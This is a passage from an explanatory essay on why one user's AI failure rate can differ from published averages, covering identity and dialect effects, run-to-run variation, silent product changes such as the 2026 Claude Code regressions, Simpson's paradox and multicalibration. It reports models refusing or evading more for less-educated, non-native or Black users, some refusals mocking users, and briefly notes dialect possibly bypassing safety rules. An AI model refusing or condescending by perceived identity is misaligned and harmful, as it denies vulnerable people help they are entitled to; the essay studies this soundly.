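- The finding about mirroring comes from three models, not all 34, and none of the 34 was a leading commercial system.
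- Zhou and colleagues tested only the first answer, and a user can often get a better one by explaining the request again.

How much a lower average score raises the failure rate also depends on how many answers were only just good enough before. An answer that drops from 4.6 to 4.3 may still do everything the user needed, while the same drop from 3.1 to 2.8 could make it useless.

### What a model infers about its user

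Language can also affect answers indirectly, by giving a model clues about who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now old models. On a test of common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English.

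Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise. Many of Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending, and some mocked their way of speaking. The experiment was artificial, since few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their biographies, most of which were written by AI, may exaggerate the effect.

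Later work suggests that such models often have the right answer but don't give it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that when the user's stated identity changed, Llama 3.3 70B's answers changed, but the factual knowledge detected inside the model stayed stable. If the model already has the knowledge, more training data alone wouldn't solve this part of the problem.

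In ordinary use, people are more likely to reveal their identity through the way they write. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions covered medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B still responded differently to people of different ethnicities, genders and ages, in some areas on more than half of the questions.

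The study measured consistency, not accuracy, but if two people get opposite answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of those answers is wrong. The results still can't be used to estimate a failure rate for either group. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues deliberately chose the questions on which the models were least certain, and a difference could be a small shift in the probability of answering "yes". The earlier conversations differed in subject as well as style, so the subject may explain part of the effect.

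Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stated identity and dialect. They asked two small open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma 3 12B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user said "I'm Black", "I'm White" or "I'm Singaporean". Other prompts gave no identity but phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user said "I'm Black" than when the user said "I'm White".

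Of these 1,743 responses, 38 were outright refusals and about 98% were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. They count as failures because users didn't get the completed sentence they had asked for, but a user could often fix them with one more message.

Haq and Saldías's counts give only limited support for their conclusion that writing in dialect gets around a model's safety rules. Gemma evaded 630 prompts from users who said they were Black, 116 in African American English, and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving out the statement of identity. Only Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, had clearly fewer than standard English. The study also used a single short instruction for each dialect, so different wording might have given a different result.

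### Why well-served users do not see the gaps

An English speaker in California who makes 10,000 requests gets a very good estimate of their own failure rate but no evidence about the rate for someone who writes in Urdu. This experience may even make the user more confident that other people's complaints are exaggerated. Friends and colleagues often share the user's language and dialect, so their experience adds little.

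Official figures may not show how failure rates differ between groups of users. Caciolai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reported no multilingual results, and a single average over all users can hide a small group's higher failure rate. A bilingual user could test both languages, but would need about 1,500 requests in each to tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 7.5%.

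People in a badly served group experience the extra failures but can't see that others have fewer. They may blame their own wording or assume that the system is equally bad for everyone. They may also notice a smaller share of their failures, for example because they find it harder to judge English text. Suppose one user has a failure rate of 5% and notices 60% of failures, while another has a rate of 7.5% and notices 40%. Each will notice about six failures in 200 requests, so they will find no difference if they compare their experiences.

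## How repeated runs, settings and updates make experiences differ

Two people who send identical requests to an AI system can get different results. The answer can vary from one run to the next, and the company behind the system can change how it works without renaming it.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

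Even then, some variation remains. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain that servers process many people's requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different machines. When the researchers repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned kept fluctuating. Such shifts are usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift can change which one the software picks and therefore all the text that follows. Two runs of an agent that takes dozens of steps can diverge at many points.

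### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often this variation changes the outcome of a task. They ran each task several times and calculated its success rate *p*. Outcome consistency is then the average over all *T* tasks of

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2p_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Suppose one system always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half, so it scores 1 overall. Another passes each task on half of its runs and scores 0. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but someone who tries a task once on the first system knows how it will turn out next time, while on the second, the chance of success is still 50% after a successful run.

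The score also gives the chance that two people with the same task get different outcomes. For a single task, that chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (1 − (2*p* − 1)²)/2. Averaged over all tasks, it is (1 − *C*)/2, which is zero for the consistent system and 50% for the inconsistent one.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where possible.

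Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' own dashboard, gives average outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Their February preprint had lower scores because an error in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Using five runs per task still makes an agent look somewhat too consistent, because the runs often split unevenly by luck. An agent that truly passed every task half the time would score 0.2 on average. Corrected for this, the scores imply that two people giving an agent the same task would get different outcomes 8% to 28% of the time, depending on the agent.

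Consistency has improved less than accuracy. Accuracy on the airline tasks rose from 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, nearly halving the failure rate. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829, lowering the chance of different outcomes from about 13% to 11%.

An agent can have high consistency because it reliably fails. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy has the same outcome consistency, 0.84, as one with 79.2%. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task, but part of the explanation may be that smaller models consistently fail more tasks.

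The results cover only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, and the newest models tested predate GPT-6 Astra. Chat products often run at temperatures above zero, so their users may see more variation than these agents showed.

### What a different wording can change

Experiences also vary because people word the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning. They divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. The average scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the lowest score solved 52.8% of tasks in the original wording, so it would solve roughly 40% after rewording.

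Most agents handled simulated technical faults, such as a tool timing out, better than rewording. Rewording lowered performance more on GAIA, where scores went as low as 0.66, than on airline requests. An airline request allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm. On an open-ended question, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search and affect every later step.

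A score near 1 can hide large differences between users, because rewording may correct as many answers as it makes wrong. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of change in eight fairly small open-weight models, using 500 problems from each of three benchmarks and an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly answered a problem asking for the total thickness of four books, both in the original wording and in a more polite version. When the problem was rewritten as a series of questions ending with the original one, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information.

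Phi-4 answered 93.4% of school mathematics problems correctly in their original wording. It answered only 38.2% correctly in every rewording, but 99.2% correctly in at least one version. The 38.2% is much lower than the accuracy a typical user would get, because one wrong answer among about 20 counts against the whole problem. If each rewording independently had a 5% chance of making a correct answer wrong, only 36% of correct answers would remain correct across 20 rewordings.

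Thakur and colleagues found that when problems were reworded, stronger models lost more correct answers than they gained. A model that already gets 93% right has little left to gain, so this doesn't mean that better models are worse at understanding people. AI models wrote the rewordings and checked that their meaning was unchanged, and the researchers didn't test whether people would agree. Some rewordings, such as a problem retold for an artist, are unlike anything a user would normally write.

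### Changes behind the same name

A user's experience also becomes outdated when the system changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates version drift, in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. Users may not notice either change, because the name on the screen can stay the same.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints, the addresses through which other software reaches a model, every hour for more than four months to find out how often such changes happen. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them involving open-weight models. The published weights of these models stay fixed, so the likely cause was a change in how a company ran them. The method detects very small shifts in probabilities, and many of these changes may have been too small for a user to notice.

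Other studies have found changes in the answers themselves. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same political actions day after day. Every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Updates could explain this, but so could news that the chatbots could find through web search. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a larger change. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had stayed the same.

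### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the best-documented case of users noticing a decline, people complained for weeks in spring 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Who it affected |
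|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who resumed a session after more than an idle hour |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort sets how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company announced the change in the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the new default.

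The bug came from an attempt to make old sessions faster and cheaper to resume. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour or more, but the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

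The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, but it also made Claude's code worse.

Because the changes affected different people at different times, they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Someone who had chosen high effort and started a new session for every task would have seen no change until April 16. Someone who kept the default effort and left sessions open overnight would have had two problems at once from March 26 to April 7. None of the three changes was in effect between April 10 and April 16, so a user might have thought the problems were over before the third change took effect. Programs that used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, its interface for developers, were unaffected.

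The programmer Simon Willison was especially exposed to the bug. He had 11 old sessions open when Anthropic published its findings, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in recent ones (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's own tests missed the scale of the problem. In those tests, medium effort had performed only slightly worse on most tasks. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. Anthropic had tested the instruction to be brief for weeks without measuring a decline. It later ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

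Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish the reports from the normal variation in user feedback. It says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* describes an audit of 6,852 session files by one user, Stella Laurenzo, which found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code. InfoQ says the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found, although Anthropic's report doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

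Users had therefore detected something real that the company's tests had missed, but a single user would have struggled to distinguish it from bad luck. If the instruction to be brief had lowered a user's success rate from 80% to 77%, then by the formula for comparing two models, the user would have needed about 2,900 tasks before the change and as many after it to detect the drop, but the instruction was in effect for only four days.

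A larger effect is easier to detect: if the bug lowered the success rate in a user's old sessions from 80% to 50%, about 36 tasks on each side would be enough. But that comparison wouldn't identify the cause. A run of harder tasks could produce the same drop, and a user can't easily tell an agent that has lost its reasoning from one that is thinking less. Even with access to the code, Anthropic took more than a week to find the bug.

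### When users see a decline that tests do not

Users complained that models had got worse long before the Claude Code case, and the cause wasn't always as clear. In 2023, they argued about whether GPT-4 was declining. A study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June versions. Willison (2023) was nonetheless sceptical of a general decline, and thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

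*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people can become harder to please even when a model stays the same. The study analyzed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. It used only pairs of models with fixed versions and covered May 2023 to August 2024.

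Voters became less willing to accept either answer from the same pair of models, though they still preferred the same models. The share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Someone who treated "both are bad" votes as a failure rate would conclude that the models were failing 50% more often.

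A change in who was voting doesn't explain the result. The increase was 1.90 points a month when each voter was compared only with themselves. Newcomers who arrived later also gave harsher first votes, which suggests they had already raised their standards elsewhere. The increase was still 1.30 points a month for easy English requests with no follow-up, so harder questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

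Improvement in other models is a plausible cause. People may judge an answer against the best they have come to expect, so a model that never changes would seem to get worse as others improve. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of all votes for "both are bad" was about the same at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

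The votes don't show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. If voters were noticing errors they used to miss, their later verdicts would be more accurate, and the apparent decline would be due to their having trusted the models too much before. Chen and colleagues also couldn't see the text of the requests, and they identified voters by network address, which several people can share. People who visit a site to compare AI models may also raise their standards faster than most users.

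The case of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, falls between these results and the Claude Code case. After users reported a decline, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) announced that the Codex team had found no single large problem that would explain a consistent decline. The team instead blamed a combination of smaller faults and changes in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

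That investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user writing as johnzfitch describes tracing a bug to a security measure that ran each time the program started. OpenAI had released the measure on October 1, 2025, a month before the team published its findings, and the user reported the cause in January 2026. It is unknown how many of the earlier complaints the bug explains, since some of those users may never have encountered it.

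## Why an average does not give one user's failure rate

A published failure rate averaged over a million requests has almost no error due to chance. It can still be far from one user's failure rate, even if the provider has counted every failure correctly.

### An average that fits nobody

Suppose that 90% of users face a failure rate of 2%, the other 10% face 32%, and everyone sends the same number of requests. The average is

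$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.32 = 0.05$$

The 5% failure rate in the running example is an average that no user faces. In 200 requests, nine in ten users should expect four failures and the other tenth should expect 64, while a user who relied on the average would expect ten. That tenth of users experiences 64% of all failures. If the provider publishes only the average, users can't distinguish this situation from one in which everybody faces 5%.

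Users here could learn more about their own failure rate from a few requests than from the average. If users notice every failure, 98% of the badly served ones would see at least three in their first 20 requests, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. This works only because the two groups' failure rates are so different. If the rates were 4% and 6%, a user could learn almost nothing from 20 requests about which group they were in.

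Measured gaps between groups are usually smaller, but averages hide them in the same way. In the customer-service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded on 45.2% of tasks with American participants overall. Its success rate was more than five points higher with speakers of standard American English and almost six points lower with speakers of African American English.

Averages of effects have the same problem. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that offered randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot, which only 17% of them used. The estimated effects on those who used it were roughly five times the average effects on everyone offered access, so the average describes neither the patients who used the chatbot nor those who didn't.

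### Counting requests or counting users

An average also depends on what is counted. Suppose a product has 1,000 users and the busiest 10% send 70% of the requests.

| Group | Users | Requests | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 | 7,000 | 2% | 140 |
| Light users | 900 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4.4% per request | 440 |

The failure rate per request is 4.4%. The average of the users' own rates is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10%, or 9.2%. Both figures are correct, but nine users in ten have a failure rate of 10%, more than twice the per-request rate.

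The rate per request can also change while each user's own failure rate stays the same. If the heavy users doubled their requests, there would be 580 failures in 17,000 requests, and the rate would fall from 4.4% to 3.4%. A company could announce this drop as an improvement in reliability.

Companies mostly publish the failure rate per request or per response, as OpenAI did for factual errors in ChatGPT. This is the right figure for a company that wants to predict its total number of failures. Someone thinking of signing up is more like a randomly chosen user, so the failure rate averaged across users would be a better starting point. They could later combine it with their own record.

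### When the better system has the worse average

Comparing two averages can be even more misleading. Suppose that each of two systems has completed 1,000 tasks:

| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 196 of 200 (98%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 676 of 1,000 (67.6%) |
| B | 760 of 800 (95%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

System A is better at both kinds of task, but its overall success rate is more than 18 points lower. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because A received mostly long tasks, which are harder for both systems.

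If a share *w* of a user's tasks are short, A's advantage for that user in percentage points is

$$3w + 10(1-w)$$

The advantage is always between 3 and 10 points, so a user who chose B for its higher average would have more failures with any mix of short and long tasks.

Users tend to give harder work to a system they trust, so a company that compares two products by their success rates in ordinary use could conclude that the better one is worse.

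The usual remedy is to compare the systems on the same kind of task, but this works only if a system can't affect how its tasks are classified. Tasks can therefore be grouped by how long they would take a human, but not by the length of the conversation, because users ask again when a system fails, which turns short conversations into long ones. The system's remaining short conversations would then be mostly successes, and it would look better on them than it was.

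Separating the results by task length alone may also not be enough. System A could fail less often than the other system on long tasks overall, yet more often on long tasks in English and on long tasks in Hindi, if a larger share of its long tasks were in the language that both systems handle better.

### Benchmarks without users

Most benchmarks give a model a complete question and score its answer. In ordinary use, a failure can also happen because the user leaves out something important or misunderstands a good answer.

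Andrew Bean and colleagues measured how much this matters in a randomized trial of language models as medical assistants, published in 2026. In the trial, 1,298 members of the British public read descriptions of medical situations, and had to identify conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked.

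*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study in which models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The failure rate was about 5% without users and more than 65% with them. People who used a model did no better than the control group. The drop in accuracy with users was smaller for the choice of care, where the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time.

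All three models are now old. The participants were also acting out a written case, whereas someone who is really ill can notice more symptoms and has more reason to read the answer carefully. The 34.5% is therefore not an estimate for patients using current products, but the trial does show that most users can fail to get the right answer from a model that is able to give it.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on four medical conversations they had written. Each conversation begins with a vague message and reveals the danger later. In nine of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. One patient reported throwing up, perhaps from food poisoning, and later turned out to be a diabetic who had skipped insulin, which can be life-threatening.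 None of the first replies included a question about chronic illness or regular medication.

A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the nine cases to zero, but only one of the three models then asked the diabetic patient about illness or medication at the start. The models did better when the danger was obvious, and all three responded to a message about chest pain with emergency warnings. Four scripted cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a model's reply can depend on whether a patient realises which facts matter.

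A model can also give bad medical advice when it has a complete description of the case. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, although it handled well-known ones such as stroke correctly. In borderline cases, its advice often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms. Two people with the same illness could therefore get different advice because of what their family or friends said.

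*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a larger trial with real users in Google's health app, offered 5,960 American adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used either of the two specially designed chatbots were more likely to feel prepared than those who used the basic one, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. The study didn't measure whether people reached the right diagnosis, so it can't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed.

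The gap also exists outside medicine. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent failed 36.4% of the time. When AI models played the customer with the same agent and tasks, the failure rate was lower for most general-purpose models, and as low as 22.2%.

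Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% when people did. The people were also playing a role, so real customers might behave differently from both.

The same experiment shows that an average can be roughly right while the individual judgments behind it are not. The benchmark scores a conversation by checking whether the agent left the company's database in the expected state. Participants said the agent succeeded in about 67% of the conversations that passed this check and about 71% of those that failed it. That works out to 68% of all conversations, close to the benchmark's 64%, but a conversation's score was almost useless for predicting what its user thought. Some users may have been wrong, because they couldn't see the database.

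Differences between models can also shrink when people use them. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave people 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark to answer with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both now old. On their own, the models differed in accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. The difference fell to nine points when people could consult the chatbot immediately, and to five when they tried to answer by themselves first. People sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes, while their incomplete questions made the stronger model less accurate than it was alone. Someone choosing between the two by benchmark scores would have expected far too large a difference.

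### The reference class problem

A provider could publish separate averages for different groups, but every user belongs to many groups at once. Suppose the failure rate is 12% for requests in Hindi, 4% for programming requests and 7% for the free version. These figures don't determine the rate for someone who makes programming requests in Hindi on the free version. It could be close to any of the three, or higher than all of them if the difficulties add up.

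Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises when an event can be classified in several ways and its probability depends on which classification we use. Many philosophers regard it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency within a group. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief.

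*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a well-known example about a rodeo. Only ten of the 1,000 people who attended paid for admission. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as a member of the audience, 10% as a Boy Scout and 33% as a Canadian.

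Alfred must have paid, because only ten people did, and nine Scouts and two Canadians would make 11 unless one person is both. But if 20 people had paid, the puzzle would remain, and the chance for the audience as a whole would be 98%.

Narrower groups match a user more closely but contain less data. Suppose a provider has checked a million requests and divides them by ten languages, 20 kinds of task, five versions of the product and four levels of experience. This makes 4,000 groups with an average of 250 requests each. The provider would then know roughly as little about each group as a user learns from 200 of their own requests. Adding a few more characteristics would leave most groups empty.

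Someone who makes thousands of requests can use their own record instead of an average across users. That record will approach their personal failure rate if their tasks and the product stay the same. But their overall rate may not apply to their next request. That request might be in Hindi, involve a spreadsheet and be the third since an update, and the user's failure rate could be different for each of these groups of requests.

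### What can be guaranteed for one person

Statisticians have proved that some guarantees are possible on average but not for every individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 units. The doctor wants the range to be right 95% of the time without assuming anything about how patients respond to the drug.

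A method called split conformal prediction puts a range around each prediction so that, on average, at least 95% of the ranges are right. A statistician fits a model to half of the available patients and measures its errors on the other half. The margin that covers about 95% of those errors becomes the margin for new patients. If new patients come from the same population, this works even when the model is poor, because a poor model has larger errors and so gives wider ranges.

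But the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients. To rule this out, the doctor might want a 95% guarantee for each exact combination of age, symptoms and other characteristics. Barber and colleagues explain that, except for combinations common enough to recur exactly, a method can offer this guarantee for every possible population only if its ranges are infinitely wide on average.

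Characteristics such as age and weight vary continuously, so the data will almost never include another patient with exactly the same values as a given patient. Without an assumption that similar patients respond similarly, the data would look the same even if that patient's response were completely unlike everyone else's. A method that must be right in every possible population therefore has to allow for any response.

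Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker goal, a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve it is to make the ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time on average. Only 0.5% of ranges are then wrong, and even if all the errors fell on a single tenth of the patients, they would affect only 5% of that tenth. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

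The same arithmetic limits what an average failure rate can reveal about a group. If the aggregate rate is *F* and a group sends a share *g* of all requests, the group's own rate can be as high as

$$\frac{F}{g}$$

or 100%, if that is lower. With an average of 5%, a group that sends a tenth of the requests could have a failure rate of 50%, and a group that sends a twentieth could see every request fail. To be sure from the average alone that no tenth of the traffic has a failure rate above 5%, the provider would need an average of 0.5%.

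These theorems concern ranges for a patient's response, but similar limits apply to failure rates. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites proofs of such limits for estimating the average outcome among people with given characteristics. A failure rate is such an average, with each failure counted as one and each success as zero.

A provider can give more useful guarantees by making assumptions, such as that similar requests fail at similar rates. This assumption is often reasonable, but the provider may not be able to detect exceptions from the data. Barber and colleagues also show that a method can give useful guarantees for a limited set of groups chosen in advance, such as patients who resemble one another.

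### Predictions that hold within many groups

Computer scientists have developed this idea of a limited set of groups into a method called multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to prevent discrimination in predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. It could also predict how likely each request to an AI system is to fail.

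In the example where a tenth of users are badly served, a prediction of 5% for everybody is well calibrated, because 5% of all requests do fail, although it is wrong for every user. Multicalibration means being calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. For every group *S* on the list and every predicted rate *v*, it requires

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S_v}[p_i] - v\,\right| \le \alpha$$

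Here *S*ᵥ contains the requests from group *S* with a predicted failure rate of *v*, and *p*ᵢ is the true chance that request *i* fails. 𝔼 is the average over those requests, and α is the largest error allowed. If the badly served users are on the list, predicting 5% for everybody now fails the test, because their actual failure rate is 32%.

An algorithm can make any set of predictions multicalibrated. It looks for a group whose predictions are wrong on average, shifts them by the average error and repeats the search. Each correction lowers the average squared error by roughly the group's share of requests times the square of the shift. In this example, raising the prediction for the badly served tenth from 5% to 32% lowers the average squared error by 0.1 × 0.27², or about 0.007. Since the squared error can't fall below zero, the algorithm must eventually stop.

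Multicalibration lets a provider account for language, task and product version together without choosing one as the right reference class. A programmer who writes in Hindi gets a single prediction, and such predictions are right on average for Hindi requests and for programming requests. They may not be right on average for Hindi programming requests unless the provider also includes that combination among the groups used for calibration.

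Small groups increase the amount of data needed more than long lists of groups do. In a simple bound from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the data needed, while halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. They then improve on this bound, but small groups still require a lot of data because few randomly chosen requests come from them. A fairly precise estimate of a 5% failure rate takes about 1,900 requests from the group. To find that many, a provider would have to check about 19,000 randomly chosen requests if the group sends 10% of the traffic, or 1.9 million if it sends 0.1%.

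If the provider already suspects that a group is badly served, it can sample that group directly, which takes far fewer checks. It still needs to know which requests failed, and users often give no sign of a failure.

Roth and Tolbert show that data can also reduce disagreement between two models' predictions. Suppose two models are equally accurate for every group checked so far but often predict different failure rates for the same request. Take the requests for which one model predicts a clearly higher rate as a new group. At least one of the models must be wrong about that group on average. Correcting that error and repeating the process brings the models' predictions closer together. By a rough calculation that ignores constant factors, about 34,000 examples would be enough to make two fairly good models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases.

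The models could still disagree about the remaining 5% of cases, or agree on a wrong answer for a group too small to affect the calculation. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains unsolved for a single individual. One user's 200 requests out of a billion are far too few for the provider to correct its predictions. If unusual wording makes that user's failure rate higher than everyone else's, the evidence will be in their own record, provided they notice the failures.

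## How users turn successes and failures into beliefs

Two users can notice the same failures and still disagree about how often the system fails. Their estimates depend on how much each outcome changes their beliefs and on which other tasks they apply those beliefs to. Researchers have measured both in experiments, mostly with simple tasks and clear feedback.

### How fast beliefs change

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults do three kinds of task with one simulated AI assistant: looking for grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Participants did these in random order, with ten trials of each. The assistant followed a script that made it right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer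 themselves or let the AI do it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

The researchers compared these estimates with the beta-binomial standard, which requires knowing how firmly each person held their starting belief. Before each task, they therefore asked what the person would think if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would think if it were wrong. Someone who would hardly change their mind has a firm prior. If the prior is worth *n*₀ earlier answers, the outcome of trial *t* should change the belief by

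$$\frac{f_t - m_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

Here *f* is one if the AI was right and zero if it was wrong, and *m* is what the person should have believed just before the trial.

Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as they should have (0.47 to 0.52 of the correct step, depending on how the researchers handled inconsistent answers). Suppose someone expects an AI to be right 60% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier answers, and it then gets nine out of ten right. Their estimate should rise to 75%, but with half the correct step it would reach only 67.5%. The user whose estimated failure rate should have fallen from 5% to 2.2% after 50 uses without a failure would still be at 3.6%.

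The figure of one half is less certain than it looks. The strictest analysis could use only 3,430 of the 7,200 updates, because many answers to the hypothetical questions were inconsistent. Random errors in those answers would also make people seem to learn too slowly even if they updated correctly. And if people overstate how much one answer would change their minds, their actual rate of learning may be closer to the right one than the comparison suggests. The average also combines slow learning with inertia, in which people don't change their belief at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) examines this distinction using the same data.

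Slow learning matters more when people start with very different beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Participants' starting belief in its accuracy was 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Those who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. Among participants with the same opinion of the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less often.

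### When one task affects beliefs about the next

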